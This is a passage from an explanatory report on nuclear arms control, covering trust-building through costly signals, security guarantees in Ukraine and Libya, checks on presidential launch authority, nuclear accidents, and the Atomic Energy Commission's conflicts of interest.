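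Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals and, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted, set no timetable. China has long objected that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. But Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat the usual Chinese demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. Scientists advising members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons think every nuclear state except Israel will or may expand its arsenal, according to Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026).

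### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iran

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it, and they must all agree on any final document. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had also dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

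The failure changed nobody's legal obligations, and inspections under the treaty do not depend on a final document. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) notes that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional dispute, which suggests that these meetings are a poor measure of support for the treaty as a whole. The president of the 2026 conference nevertheless called a third failure "disastrous".

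The loss of access in Iran matters more for verification. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and, together with Israel, went to war with Iran again in February 2026. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that, at the time of the conference, Iran had still not let IAEA inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. Years earlier, Coe and Vaynman had used their theory to explain why Iran's 2015 agreement with the major powers provided close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might learn what to bomb. The attacks showed Iran that admitting inspectors would not protect a site. They do not show that inspectors supplied the targets, because American and Israeli intelligence services had their own information about Iran's plants.

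Iran may be keeping inspectors out because it is hiding enriched uranium, because it fears that their findings would help its enemies plan another attack, or for both reasons. When Saddam Hussein turned inspectors away from his palaces, his motives were similarly unclear, and American officials wrongly concluded that he was hiding banned weapons.

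## How rivals make their promises believable

Inspectors can report whether a government has destroyed its missiles, but they can't predict whether it will build more once its rival has disarmed. A state that is thinking of giving up a weapon therefore has to judge whether its rival means well now and whether the rival will keep its word later, when the state can no longer punish a betrayal. A government can show good intentions by making concessions that a hostile government would refuse. Concessions reveal much less about what that government will do in ten years, so states that fear a later betrayal often seek a guarantee, a third party's promise to protect whoever has disarmed.

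### Why a concession has to cost something

Governments say they want peace whether they mean it or are preparing an attack, because they lose nothing by saying it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled how states can learn more from costly signals, acts that a government with bad intentions would find too expensive or risky to imitate. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

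In Kydd's model, two states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or refuse, and then choose again after seeing what the other did. A peaceful state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a partner that cooperates. Each state knows only its own type. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, later tested the model on people, using these payoffs for the second round:

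| Outcome for the player | Peaceful player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| The player exploits the other | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both refuse | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The other exploits the player | $0 | $0 |

Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful. The minimum trust with these payoffs is one-half, so in a single round even two peaceful players would refuse. Adding an earlier round, with payoffs α times as large, can change this. A hostile player who cooperates in the earlier round gives up α × 33 cents, whatever the other player does. In return, it may fool a peaceful opponent into cooperating in the second round, and exploiting that opponent would earn it 67 cents more than mutual refusal. Since only one opponent in three is peaceful, the deception is worth about 22 cents on average, which is less than the hostile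 player gives up if α is more than two-thirds.

A peaceful player who cooperates in the first round loses α × 33 cents if the opponent is hostile, but gains the same amount if the opponent is peaceful and cooperates too. Its expected loss is therefore α × 11 cents. It also has a one-in-three chance of earning an extra 67 cents from mutual cooperation in the second round, which is worth about 22 cents. It should take the risk as long as α is no more than 2. If α is between two-thirds and 2, only peaceful players cooperate in the first round, so they can recognise each other.

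More generally, if *t* is the probability that the other player is peaceful, and *t* is below one-half, α must be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Some suitable value always exists, so Kydd concluded that peaceful states can reassure each other however distrustful they are at first. But the range shrinks quickly as *t* falls. If *t* is one in ten, the first round must be worth between a fifth and a quarter as much as the second. Governments cannot measure *t* or α nearly that precisely. Political scientists known as offensive realists doubt that suitable concessions exist in practice, because any concession large enough to convince a frightened rival may be too dangerous to make.

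What leaders say can sometimes help rivals judge their intentions. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes leaders whose announcements cause businesses to spend heavily preparing for cooperation. A leader who intends to cheat may not want to mislead those businesses, so the announcement is some evidence of good faith.

*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) points out that a state that rewards every friendly act gets more cooperation now but learns less about whom it is dealing with, because hostile states then have a reason to act friendly. A concession also does no good if the other side mistakes it for a threat. Kydd found that mistrust alone would seldom lead peaceful states into conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, show that this may not hold when states deal with each other repeatedly,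 because one misread act can start a long conflict. The risk of such conflicts can remain substantial even when misreadings are very rare.

### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1989

Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985 and set out to convince Western governments that his country was no longer a threat. His early gestures required little sacrifice. In August 1985 he halted Soviet nuclear tests, but American officials dismissed this as propaganda because the Soviet Union had recently completed many tests and could resume them at any time. Kydd regarded the INF Treaty of 1987 as the first important costly signal. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

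Larger concessions followed. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988. That December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. In 1989 he let the region's communist governments fall, whereas earlier Soviet leaders had sent troops to crush reform in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

A Soviet leader planning to invade Western Europe would have needed the tanks and territory in Eastern Europe that Gorbachev gave up. One who wanted only security could spare them, because thousands of nuclear warheads still protected the Soviet Union from attack. The concessions were large enough to be convincing without exposing the country to conquest. They were much riskier for Gorbachev's own government, because the loss of Eastern Europe encouraged independence movements inside the Soviet Union, which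 broke up in 1991.

Economic decline may explain the Soviet retreat just as well as peaceful intentions do. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise the burden that military spending and an empire placed on a failing economy. A hostile but exhausted government might also have withdrawn its tanks, hoping to return when it was stronger. Western leaders could see that the Soviet Union had become less dangerous without knowing exactly why. Kydd's model also allows several patterns of behaviour under similar conditions, so its fit with this history is only modest evidence for it.

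### Reforms at home as a signal

Gorbachev's domestic reforms may have begun to reassure the West before his arms cuts did. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, summarised in Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, that domestic policies are often better than arms cuts for starting to build trust. The benefit of scrapping a missile depends heavily on whether the rival scraps one too, but a government that frees its newspapers gets most of the benefits and drawbacks whatever its rival does, so it can act on its real preferences without much fear of exploitation.

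McManus and her coauthors add this idea to a model like Kydd's. With their illustrative payoffs, a peaceful government will make a reform even if it is certain that its rival will take advantage, provided that more than 45 per cent of the payoff does not depend on the rival's choice. Such a reform can also be dramatic, so the government does not have to find a concession of exactly the right size.

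In December 1986, Gorbachev freed the physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. He later allowed more emigration, a freer press and some private business. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, recalled that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. In May 1988, months before Gorbachev announced the tank withdrawals, President Reagan said he no longer thought of the Soviet Union as an evil empire. But the two leaders had already signed the INF Treaty, so one cannot tell from the order of events how much the reforms changed Reagan's view and how much the missile cuts did.

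A policy can reassure another government and still be inhumane. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was a communist agent. While the United States withheld its support, he cracked down on communists and began reorganising the economy. By the end of the year, President Kennedy had received him at the White House. The repression that showed the Americans his foreign policy would suit them also gave Koreans on the left good reason to fear him.

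### Testing the theory on students

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round game with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates at Purdue University. They randomly paired the players, assigned each a type, peaceful or hostile, and repeated the game between 24 and 43 times in each of 18 sessions. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After seeing the partner's first choice, each player guessed the partner's type and earned 50 cents if correct.

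Cooperation in the first round was stronger evidence that a player was peaceful when more was at stake, as Kydd had predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 per cent, but many peaceful players were too cautious to cooperate at those stakes. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had an intermediate value.

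Even so, they cooperated far less than the theory predicted. The predicted outcome was that every peaceful pair would cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. The highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 per cent, or 54 per cent among players who started with high trust. When initial trust was low, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes.

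Many players were too pessimistic, which lowered their expected earnings. Under high trust, with a first round worth 0.6 times the second, players who cooperated first could expect to earn about 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for those who refused. Yet peaceful players refused 43 per cent of the time across the conditions in which cooperating was the better choice. Those who refused were also worse at judging their partners, guessing correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

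Diplomats may reason more carefully than students, but they have to estimate their rival's intentions without being told the odds, and they risk much more than a dollar. They also answer to voters. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on the American public, Kim (2022) found that people took another country's aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but were sceptical of its conciliatory ones. A real government would probably need to make more concessions, over a longer period, than Kydd's model suggests.

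### Why disarming is the dangerous moment

Gorbachev's concessions were evidence of his own intentions, but they could not bind his successors. Even the same leader may be newly tempted to break a promise once the other side has disarmed. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A party makes a promise sincerely but will later have good reason to break it, and has no way to bind itself to keep it. Two sides can face this problem even if each believes that the other means well today.

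Rivals in civil wars find it especially hard to make believable promises. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. The enemies held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied, and drafted at least a ceasefire in all but one of those 17. But according to Walter's *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, they signed and carried out a successful settlement in only eight.

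Walter's explanation is that two states can make peace and keep their armies, but a government and the rebels fighting it have to merge or disband theirs. Once the rebels disarm, they can neither enforce the agreement nor survive an attack. Disarming in stages only delays the point at which one side can no longer defend itself, and its enemy can wait until then. New courts and police forces offer little reassurance, because they are untested and staffed by former enemies. People who would die if a plan failed might reject it even if it were 95 per cent safe.

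A strong outside power can make the promises of rivals in a civil war believable by protecting both sides until a new national army exists. Walter found that negotiations always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the fighters' ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed otherwise. To be believed, the outside power needs its own interest in keeping the peace, enough force to punish either side, and a visible sign of resolve. When Zimbabwe's guerrillas gathered at assembly points in 1979 and 1980, a British-led force of little more than a thousand soldiers watched over them. It could not have won a large battle, but an attack on it might have drawn Britain into the war. Walter later extended the study to 1992 in *Committing to Peace* and again found that civil wars were rarely settled without active outside help.

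Seventeen negotiations are too few to support a firm rule, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to last. Walter also notes that no guarantee can end a war that the combatants want to continue. But her argument explains why enemies who had settled their main disputes so often went back to fighting.

A weak guarantee can be disastrous for the people who rely on it. In 1993 Rwanda's government and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front signed a peace agreement, and the United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers. Extremists began murdering the Tutsi minority in April 1994 and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. The Security Council then voted to cut the force to 270. The rebels had not yet disarmed, and their army ended the genocide that July.

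### What Ukraine gave up

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, along with 176 long-range missiles and several dozen bombers. It also had thousands of smaller nuclear weapons, which the army moved to Russia by May 1992. Only the United States and Russia had more warheads. Ukraine controlled the bases and many of the troops who guarded them, but officers in Moscow kept the launch codes. An agreement between the former Soviet republics required Russia's president to get Ukraine's consent before firing the weapons, though he could physically have fired them without Ukraine's help.

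In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear arsenal because nothing else would reliably deter Russia and no Western state would promise to defend Ukraine. The country had good engineers, a factory in Dnipropetrovsk that had built some of the missiles, and years of physical access to the warheads. Its engineers might eventually have replaced the locks on the warheads or reused the nuclear material in new weapons. Later events have made Mearsheimer's warning about Russia look more accurate than his critics' confident dismissals.

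Others thought the arsenal would have been of little use. The missiles were designed to reach the United States and were poorly suited to hitting Moscow, about 1,000 kilometres away. Russian specialists serviced the warheads, and Ukraine had no plant that could replace them as they aged. Steven Miller, who argued against Mearsheimer at the time, expected a Ukrainian arsenal to be vulnerable and to make a crisis with Russia more dangerous. Ukraine would also have had to pay for new weapons when prices were rising a hundredfold in a single year. Washington and Moscow would both have opposed the arsenal, and Ukraine depended on Western aid and Russian gas.

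Ukraine could probably have built a small usable nuclear force in time, but while doing so it would have been poor, isolated and open to attack. Nuclear weapons also might not have deterred the invasion of Crimea. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, presumably because it did not expect Britain to destroy Buenos Aires over them. Ukraine would have found it just as hard to threaten Moscow credibly over Crimea, when Russia could answer with a far larger arsenal. A Ukrainian bomb might have done more to deter the attempt to capture Kyiv in 2022, because that attack threatened Ukraine's survival.

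### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine agreed in January 1994 to send its remaining warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, debt relief and American aid. According to Euromaidan Press (2014), it also asked for guarantees like those in an alliance, but none of the nuclear powers would give them. On 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States instead signed the Budapest Memorandum, as Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The last warheads left in June 1996.

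The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter allows. The National Security Archive's text of the *Budapest Memorandum* (1994) also rules out economic coercion. OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* explains that they promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek immediate help from the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". None of the three promised to send troops. The English text calls these promises "assurances" because the Americans insisted on it, although the Ukrainian text uses the word for guarantees.

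Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine called for the promised consultations, but Russia's foreign minister refused to take part. That March, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution rejecting Crimea's referendum on joining Russia. President Putin suggested that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, and that Russia had promised this state nothing. The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* records that Ukraine registered the document in October 2014, almost twenty years after signing it.

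Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, breaking its main promise. Britain and the United States sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not fight. They had promised so little that this arguably kept their commitments.

The memorandum met few of Walter's conditions. Britain and the United States had the strength to defend Ukraine, but in 1994 neither thought its own security depended on doing so, and neither stationed troops there. Russia, the country Ukraine most feared, was also a signatory and could veto the only international response the memorandum mentioned. Ukraine therefore shows what can happen to a country that disarms without a real guarantee, but it does not show a real guarantee failing.

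### Libya

Libya gave up far less than Ukraine did. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to end his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and limit his missiles. He had bought enrichment machinery and a bomb design from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, but his scientists were probably years from building a weapon. The United States lifted its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations in 2006. Neither Britain nor the United States promised to keep Gaddafi in power.

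In 2011 Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, and the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months, until rebels captured and killed him. From a dictator's point of view, he had disarmed, and then the governments he bargained with helped to overthrow him. But if Libya had had a nuclear weapon, nobody might have dared to intervene to protect the people in Benghazi. A guarantee strong enough to reassure Gaddafi would have protected him from his own citizens as well as from foreign attack.

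### Whether these cases have discouraged disarmament

In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming in order to attack it. The attack on Libya may help explain why North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons, but not why it built them, since it had already tested them in 2006 and 2009. But a government might also cite Libya to justify a decision it had made for other reasons.

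Iran's supreme leader also mocked Gaddafi for surrendering his nuclear programme. Yet in 2015, after Gaddafi's death and Russia's seizure of Crimea, Iran accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, so neither case had made a bargain impossible. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Other governments considering a similar bargain may see this as a more relevant warning than Ukraine or Libya.

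No country has given up nuclear weapons since 1996, when the last warheads left Ukraine and Belarus. Russia's broken promises to Ukraine might explain this, but disarmament was already rare. Before the Soviet Union broke up, only South Africa had dismantled its own bombs. With so few cases, nobody can say how many governments would have disarmed if Russia had kept its word.

Finland and Sweden, which have no nuclear weapons, responded to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine by joining NATO, which gave them the kind of alliance promise that Ukraine had failed to obtain. South Korea has relied on such a promise from the United States for decades. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops there to make the promise more believable, but polls show that most South Koreans would like their country to have its own nuclear weapons. According to the University of Oxford's *America's deep political divisions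 eroding trust, new study finds*, Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown found that political polarisation in the United States weakens foreign confidence in its commitments, including its nuclear guarantees, whichever party is in power. A new president can also withdraw troops that a predecessor stationed abroad to back a promise.

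## Checks on the people who hold nuclear weapons

An American nuclear guarantee is worth little unless the weapons would work when a president ordered their use. But allies would be as alarmed as enemies if an officer could fire them without an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, which War on the Rocks, a defence website, explains as a demand that the weapons always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. The two aims conflict because most devices that block an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one. An officer who needs a code from his superiors cannot start a war alone, but he also cannot retaliate if an enemy has killed everyone who knew the code.

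The US Air Force tries to prevent unauthorized launches while making sure real orders are carried out by having its missile crews vote. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. Suppose each crew has a one-in-10,000 chance of trying to launch without an order and a one-in-ten chance of failing to carry out a real one. If the crews act independently, the risks of an unauthorized launch and of a failure to launch when ordered depend heavily on how many votes a launch requires.

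| Votes needed from five crews | Chance of a launch without an order | Chance that an ordered launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,200 |
| Five | practically zero | 41 per cent |

Requiring votes from two of the five crews instead of one makes a rogue launch 5,000 times less likely, and a real order still almost always succeeds. This estimate assumes that the crews act independently, which they would not if they all received the same mistaken order. The rule also means that three crews could refuse an order they thought was wrong without stopping the launch.

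### Safeguards against officers and agencies

The first American safeguard was to keep bombs away from the armed forces. President Truman had taken little part in the army's plans to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki and had let them go ahead. On 10 August 1945, the day after the second bombing, General Groves reported that a third bomb would soon be ready. The army's chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that nobody was to drop it without the president's express authority. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave custody of the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed. Its first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had led the consultants behind the plan for international ownership.

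The early bombs had no locks, so custody was the only physical barrier to misuse. In 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, wanted the armed forces to hold the weapons. Truman refused, saying he did not want a "dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

Military planners thought civilian custody was too slow once the Soviet Union had its own bombs, so the armed forces took over most of the stockpile during the 1950s. By 1959 President Eisenhower had also given some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack could therefore start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet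 Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack.

Later presidents withdrew these permissions, and Knight-Boyle reports that the last one apparently ended in 1992. Better warning and communications had made them less necessary. Arceneaux argues that states that delegate authority to lower commanders early in a crisis make nuclear escalation more likely.

The two-person rule guards against one person misusing a nuclear weapon. Nobody may work on or launch a weapon alone, and each person must know enough to recognise when the other does something wrong. The rule does not protect against two people who conspire, or who both carry out a bad order.

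Coded locks prevent a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters a code that higher authorities hold. They guard against unauthorized use by anyone who has physical possession of the weapon, including thieves, allied troops and the country's own officers. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* dates these locks to the 1960s, when the United States had bombs at allied bases in Europe. The locks let the armed forces keep weapons at hand while the president kept some of the control that civilian custody had once provided. But submarine crews did not fully lose the technical ability to launch without outside permission until 1997. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force, which the locks were meant to restrain, had once set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they could not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this.

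Screening guards against people who might become unstable or open to blackmail. Supervisors and doctors look for heavy drinking, drug use, mental illness and serious debt, and can remove someone from nuclear duty at any time. In the 1970s the armed forces removed several thousand people a year. Screening also depends on colleagues reporting one another, which they may be reluctant to do. In 2014, for example, investigators looking into drug use found that dozens of missile officers in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

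### The president's sole authority

None of these safeguards restrains the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A president proves his identity with a personal code, which does not test his judgement. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

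The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, writes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but their doubts are more likely to lead to discussion and changes to the order than to refusal. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that senior officers would ask why they were suddenly discussing nuclear weapons. He thought it theoretically possible but implausible that they would simply carry out an illegal order. A missile crew underground would know far less than he would and would have to assume that its superiors had checked that the order was legal.

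Officials have sometimes tried to add their own checks. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour and told military officials to consult him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear order. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley told officers to call him if President Trump gave such an order. Neither man had the legal power to block a nuclear order. Their instructions might have prevented a disaster, but they also replaced an elected president's authority with the personal judgement of unelected officials.

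The main argument for sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine in perhaps half that time. After detection and communications, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If a second official had to agree, that person might disagree or already be dead. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports a concern that limits on the president would delay a response and make deterrence less credible. Other nuclear states face similar pressures, and Wellerstein (2020) finds that practically all of them give the decision to one leader.

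But Truman took control to prevent unnecessary use, and a president considering a first strike usually has time to ask others. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, two former White House security officials, responded in the Los Angeles Times with *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026). They want Congress to require a president to at least consult its leaders before using nuclear weapons first, unless war has been declared or a nuclear attack is imminent. Slovic and McDermott's *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) argues that one leader's psychology can increase nuclear risk.

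Several bills would restrict first use. One would require Congress to approve it, and another would require the defence secretary to certify that an order was valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require the attorney general's certification, except during an enemy attack. Knight-Boyle objects that officials might argue about whether an attack was imminent, and that giving appointees a veto over the commander-in-chief might be unconstitutional. A president could also choose compliant appointees, although needing their signatures might still slow an impulsive order. Congressional leaders would be a stronger check because the president cannot dismiss them.

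The risk may be greatest during a war. Greg Weaver, a former official on the military's Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he worried little about a president starting a nuclear war on an ordinary day, but saw little protection against one who became erratic during a war. A wartime president could more easily give a legal justification for a strike, and the exceptions in some reforms would apply just when advisers were most afraid. Kos found in *A Sobering Duty* that past presidents generally tried to avoid nuclear use and consulted their advisers, but did not always follow the advice. Their record is reassuring, but future presidents may act differently.

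Another proposal would give the president more time. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina would take land-based missiles off alert, so that a false alarm could not lead to a launch within minutes. Weaver replies that some missiles might not restart properly, and that in a crisis two rivals might race to put theirs back on alert. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best system available while nuclear weapons exist. That conclusion depends on rejecting every alternative that has serious drawbacks, though sole authority has them too. The need for speed is a good reason to let one person order retaliation, but it does much less to justify letting that person start a nuclear war.

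### Accidents and near-accidents

A safeguard can also create a new way to fail. In a 1993 book that drew on formerly classified archives, the political scientist Scott Sagan described a series of close calls with American nuclear weapons. One involved a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, on 21 January 1968. The United States kept a bomber circling over Thule because the radar at its base there would give early warning of a Soviet attack. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether an enemy had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed.

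That day, foam cushions that someone had put near a heating vent caught fire. Six of the seven crew members ejected and survived. The empty plane hit the sea ice about twelve kilometres from the base, and conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs blew up, scattering plutonium. The bombs' design made a nuclear explosion very unlikely, and none occurred. But if the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded there, American commanders would have lost both the radar and the plane whose crew was supposed to tell them why they had lost contact with the base. They might easily have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun. The air force soon stopped flying bombers on alert with nuclear weapons aboard.

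In *Limits of safety*, a conference paper, Sagan gives three reasons to expect such failures. Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often share a hidden weakness, so one fault disables several of them. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes others. People's own interests also limit what the organisation learns from accidents. The American nuclear command system is complex, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it has 250 separate systems on the ground, in aircraft and in space.

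The third problem occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana hurried to get their first Minuteman missiles ready and broke the safety rules by rigging the equipment so that they could launch the missiles independently. Sagan found that when investigators came after the crisis, people at the base altered the evidence to hide the violation. Their superiors therefore lost a chance to correct the weakness.

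### Whether organisations can be made highly reliable

Sagan was taking sides in a wider dispute about dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that serious accidents are "normal" in complex, tightly coupled systems, because nobody can foresee every way small faults might combine. Todd La Porte and other Berkeley researchers were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews do dangerous work every day with few disasters. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features that such researchers recommend, including constant training, learning from near-misses and practising for imagined failures.

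The two sides disagree about what extra safeguards and training can achieve. The optimists expect a second device or person to catch the mistakes of the first. Sagan replies that each addition also makes the system harder to understand, and that people may take more risks because they think a backup will protect them. La Porte objected in 1994 that Sagan was attacking a straw man. He said his group had described how some unusually safe organisations worked and had never claimed to know how to make every organisation safe.

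No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or without authorisation in about eighty years, which gives some support to the hopeful view. But even if the risk were 1 per cent a year, there would be a 45 per cent chance of going eighty years without such an explosion, so the clean record alone cannot prove that the risk is tiny. Near-accidents are useful but ambiguous evidence, since one may mean that the last safeguard worked as intended.

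*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. One reason for doubt is that reliability and safety differ. A missile crew that obeys every valid order is perfectly reliable, but its obedience would make it more dangerous if a president acted on a false alarm. Aircraft carrier crews also practise landing planes every day, whereas no country has fought a nuclear war against another nuclear-armed power. Training can prevent many ordinary mistakes, but someone outside the organisation still has to look for those its members miss or conceal.

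### The Atomic Energy Commission as judge of its own work

The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons and was itself responsible for protecting the public from the dangers of that work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also required it to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate reactor safety. A safety finding that delayed a weapons test or discouraged investors therefore hindered the commission's other goals.

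The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest affected what it told people about fallout. The commission began testing bombs in Nevada in 1951 and repeatedly assured people living downwind that they were in no danger. After fallout spoiled photographic film, it agreed to warn film manufacturers before tests, but it did not warn families whose children drank contaminated milk. In 1953 thousands of sheep died in Utah after grazing downwind, and the commission publicly denied that radiation was to blame. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests might eventually cause between 10,000 and 75,000 cases of thyroid cancer.

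The commission was no more open about reactors. In the mid-1960s its scientists updated a study of possible accidents and found that the worst could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The commission did not release this work until 1973.

The Atomic Energy Commission had also inherited a secret from the wartime bomb project. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how the body retained it, and most of the patients did not know what they were receiving. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, reports that the commission's leaders reacted strongly when they learned of the injections in 1947 but decided to keep them secret, "evidently for reasons not directly related to national security". An internal memo that April had warned about public opinion and lawsuits, and secrecy rules meant to protect the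 country also shielded the commission from its own citizens.

Officials wrote rules that year requiring patients' consent. But according to the American Institute of Physics, the later inquiry found that such guidelines often went unpublished or did not reach the experimenters. The commission could therefore have a sound rule without anybody checking whether doctors followed it.

By the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission's own safety experts were publicly disputing its assurances that emergency cooling would prevent a reactor meltdown. In October 1974, Congress passed a law that abolished the commission and gave research and weapons production to one new agency and the regulation of civilian reactors to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

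The plutonium injections attracted little attention until 1993, when the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in *The Albuquerque Tribune*. President Clinton appointed an advisory committee in January 1994. According to the National Library of Medicine, the committee investigated government-sponsored experiments and deliberate releases of radiation between 1944 and 1974. Its report, published in October 1995, identified about 4,000 experiments. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers that probably did no physical harm, but the committee found that the government had wronged many people by experimenting on them without their knowledge. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of twelve people injected with plutonium or uranium, nearly all of whom had died by then.

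### Separating the operator from the judge

The organisation that runs a dangerous technology should not also decide whether it is safe. An operator gains from every test or reactor it completes and may never face the accident it failed to prevent. Its inspectors may be honest but still depend for promotion on people who want the work to continue. The same conflict arises when aircraft makers certify their own planes. A separate body has less reason to hide bad news, but a law must also give it access to secrets and the power to stop the work.

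The 1974 reform achieved only part of this. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. The new agency had inherited staff and habits from the old commission along with its duties.

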